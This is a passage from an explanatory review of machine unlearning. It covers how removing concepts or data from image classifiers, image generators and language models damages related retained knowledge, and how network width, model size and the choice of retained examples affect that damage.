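One such property is where the model stores biology. Selective Gradient Masking both moves biology into particular weights and separates its activations, and either change could reduce the damage. Lee and colleagues found that unlearning works no better when limited to the weights that store the knowledge. This is weak evidence against location as the explanation, because their models stored the knowledge in randomly chosen places. Wybitul and colleagues measured only activations, so nobody knows how much the weights that matter for biology overlapped with those that matter for other topics in each model. The experiment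 therefore supports a link between damage and overlapping representations, but it doesn't directly test whether damage is linked to Jaccard overlap between masks.

The models also differed in how well they predicted text before unlearning, and masked training is known to make a model worse at biology even with the reserved weights in place. Wybitul and colleagues allow for this by measuring the rise in each model's loss from its own starting point. But the same 0.4 rise could still mean that one model lost a larger share of its knowledge than another.

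Each level of masking also had only one model. The five seeds varied only the unlearning, so the error ranges leave out differences between original training runs. Those differences can be large, as they were in Michaud and colleagues' small networks. Training several models at each level would show whether the exception under RMU was a quirk of one training run.

### Wider networks and larger models

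The size of a network may also affect the damage. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) trained the same image classifiers at up to 21 widths, from too narrow to fit the training data to wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of it. They tuned five unlearning methods separately for each width and used them to make the networks forget between 200 and 1,000 pictures.

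The wide networks usually gave the better tradeoff. Unlearning made it harder for an outsider to identify the forgotten pictures, or changed the labels the network gave them, with a reasonable loss of test accuracy. Narrow networks gained less, and some scored well on privacy only because they had never memorised much. One method, which encourages small weights while training only on retained data, failed to change the labels of forgotten pictures in wide networks because it never used those pictures.

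Alon and Dar also examined where the changes happened. They took 300 flat slices through the space of possible pictures, each passing through three training pictures, including one forgotten picture. They compared the network's labels before and after unlearning at 2,500 grid points on each slice. Wide networks usually changed their labels more near the forgotten pictures and less elsewhere.

This fits the earlier example, where adding a second retained input made clean removal impossible because two weights can't satisfy three independent constraints. A third weight might allow it. A wider network has more ways to change one output while keeping the others fixed, even if every weight matters for all of them. However, Alon and Dar removed scattered pictures, some of which a wide network may have memorised. They didn't remove whole classes, which depend more on general features.

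Results for large models are mixed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that language models of different sizes forgot roughly equally well, but the larger ones kept more of their other abilities. In models that take both pictures and text, *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found less damage with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. The paper suggests that redundant parameters absorb some of the disturbance, but it didn't test that explanation. It also found that damage increased as the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data.

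*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones of the same kind. After unlearning, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 93.68% on the people it was meant to remember, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 64.03%. The larger model had also forgotten more, so part of this difference comes from the usual tradeoff between forgetting and retention.

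### Which retained examples the method uses

The choice of retained data can matter more than any of this. Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed "football field" from Stable Diffusion three times with SPARE, changing only the retained scenes that the method trained on. The table shows the change in a score for how well each picture matches its prompt, where a more negative number means more damage:

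| Scene | Usual retained set | Only sports scenes | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (removed) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Abbey | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

With the usual retained set, removing the football field class damaged the indoor basketball court class more than it damaged the football field class. When the retained set contained only sports scenes, the basketball class was almost unaffected, and the football class was removed more thoroughly. The original model was the same each time, so its internal overlap between the two classes can't explain the difference.

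This small experiment tested only one target and one method, but its results agree with Cheng and colleagues' results for fish. Both suggest that unlearning damages similar concepts partly because the methods do too little to protect them. A retained set that covers everything may contain very few examples of the concepts most at risk.

Wybitul and colleagues' results for related topics fit this too. Their methods trained on general text but never on medicine or chemistry, and those two topics suffered more damage than general ones. Some of the difference must be due to similarity, but some may be because training didn't protect medicine and chemistry.

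### Damage that retraining would also cause

Networks retrained without a class also confuse it with similar classes, so not every change near the removed class is a fault. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that networks retrained without automobiles tend to classify them as trucks, and *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) reports that a network retrained without beavers mixes their activations with those of shrews.

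But these are changes in how the network treats the *forgotten* pictures. In image classifiers, there is little sign that retraining also makes the network worse at recognising similar retained classes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a network retrained without aquarium fish recognised 83.92% of the other fish, compared with 80.00% for the original. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, retraining without sketches of tigers left accuracy on the retained classes at about 96%. The falls of 75% for lions and 77 points for other fish are therefore genuine collateral damage.

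Some methods also forget more than retraining does. The network retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38.40% of them "fish", presumably because they look like other fish. Cheng and colleagues deliberately aim for 0%, which they consider the better goal for harmful or biased material. Reaching 0% requires teaching the network to treat aquarium fish differently from other fish, which retraining does not do. The conflict between forgetting and retention therefore comes partly from this stricter goal, not from overlap alone.

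*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts damage to a retained example only if retraining without the forget set would have preserved that example. By this stricter count, several methods still systematically harm pictures similar to the forget set.

The studies of image generators can't make this distinction, because they compare the edited model with the original. A generator retrained without any pictures of dogs might draw worse puppies and labradors, if only because pictures of puppies and labradors are also pictures of dogs. Both are among the neighbours that Wang and colleagues used for "dog", the concept with the lowest neighbour preservation. A generator retrained without pictures of horses would still have pictures of donkeys to learn from, so much less of the damage to donkeys after removing horses is likely to be legitimate.

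In language models, some loss on related topics is legitimate. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model had a 7% compute penalty on those topics just because it was trained without the biology articles, so an unlearning method that caused no loss there would not meet the retraining standard.
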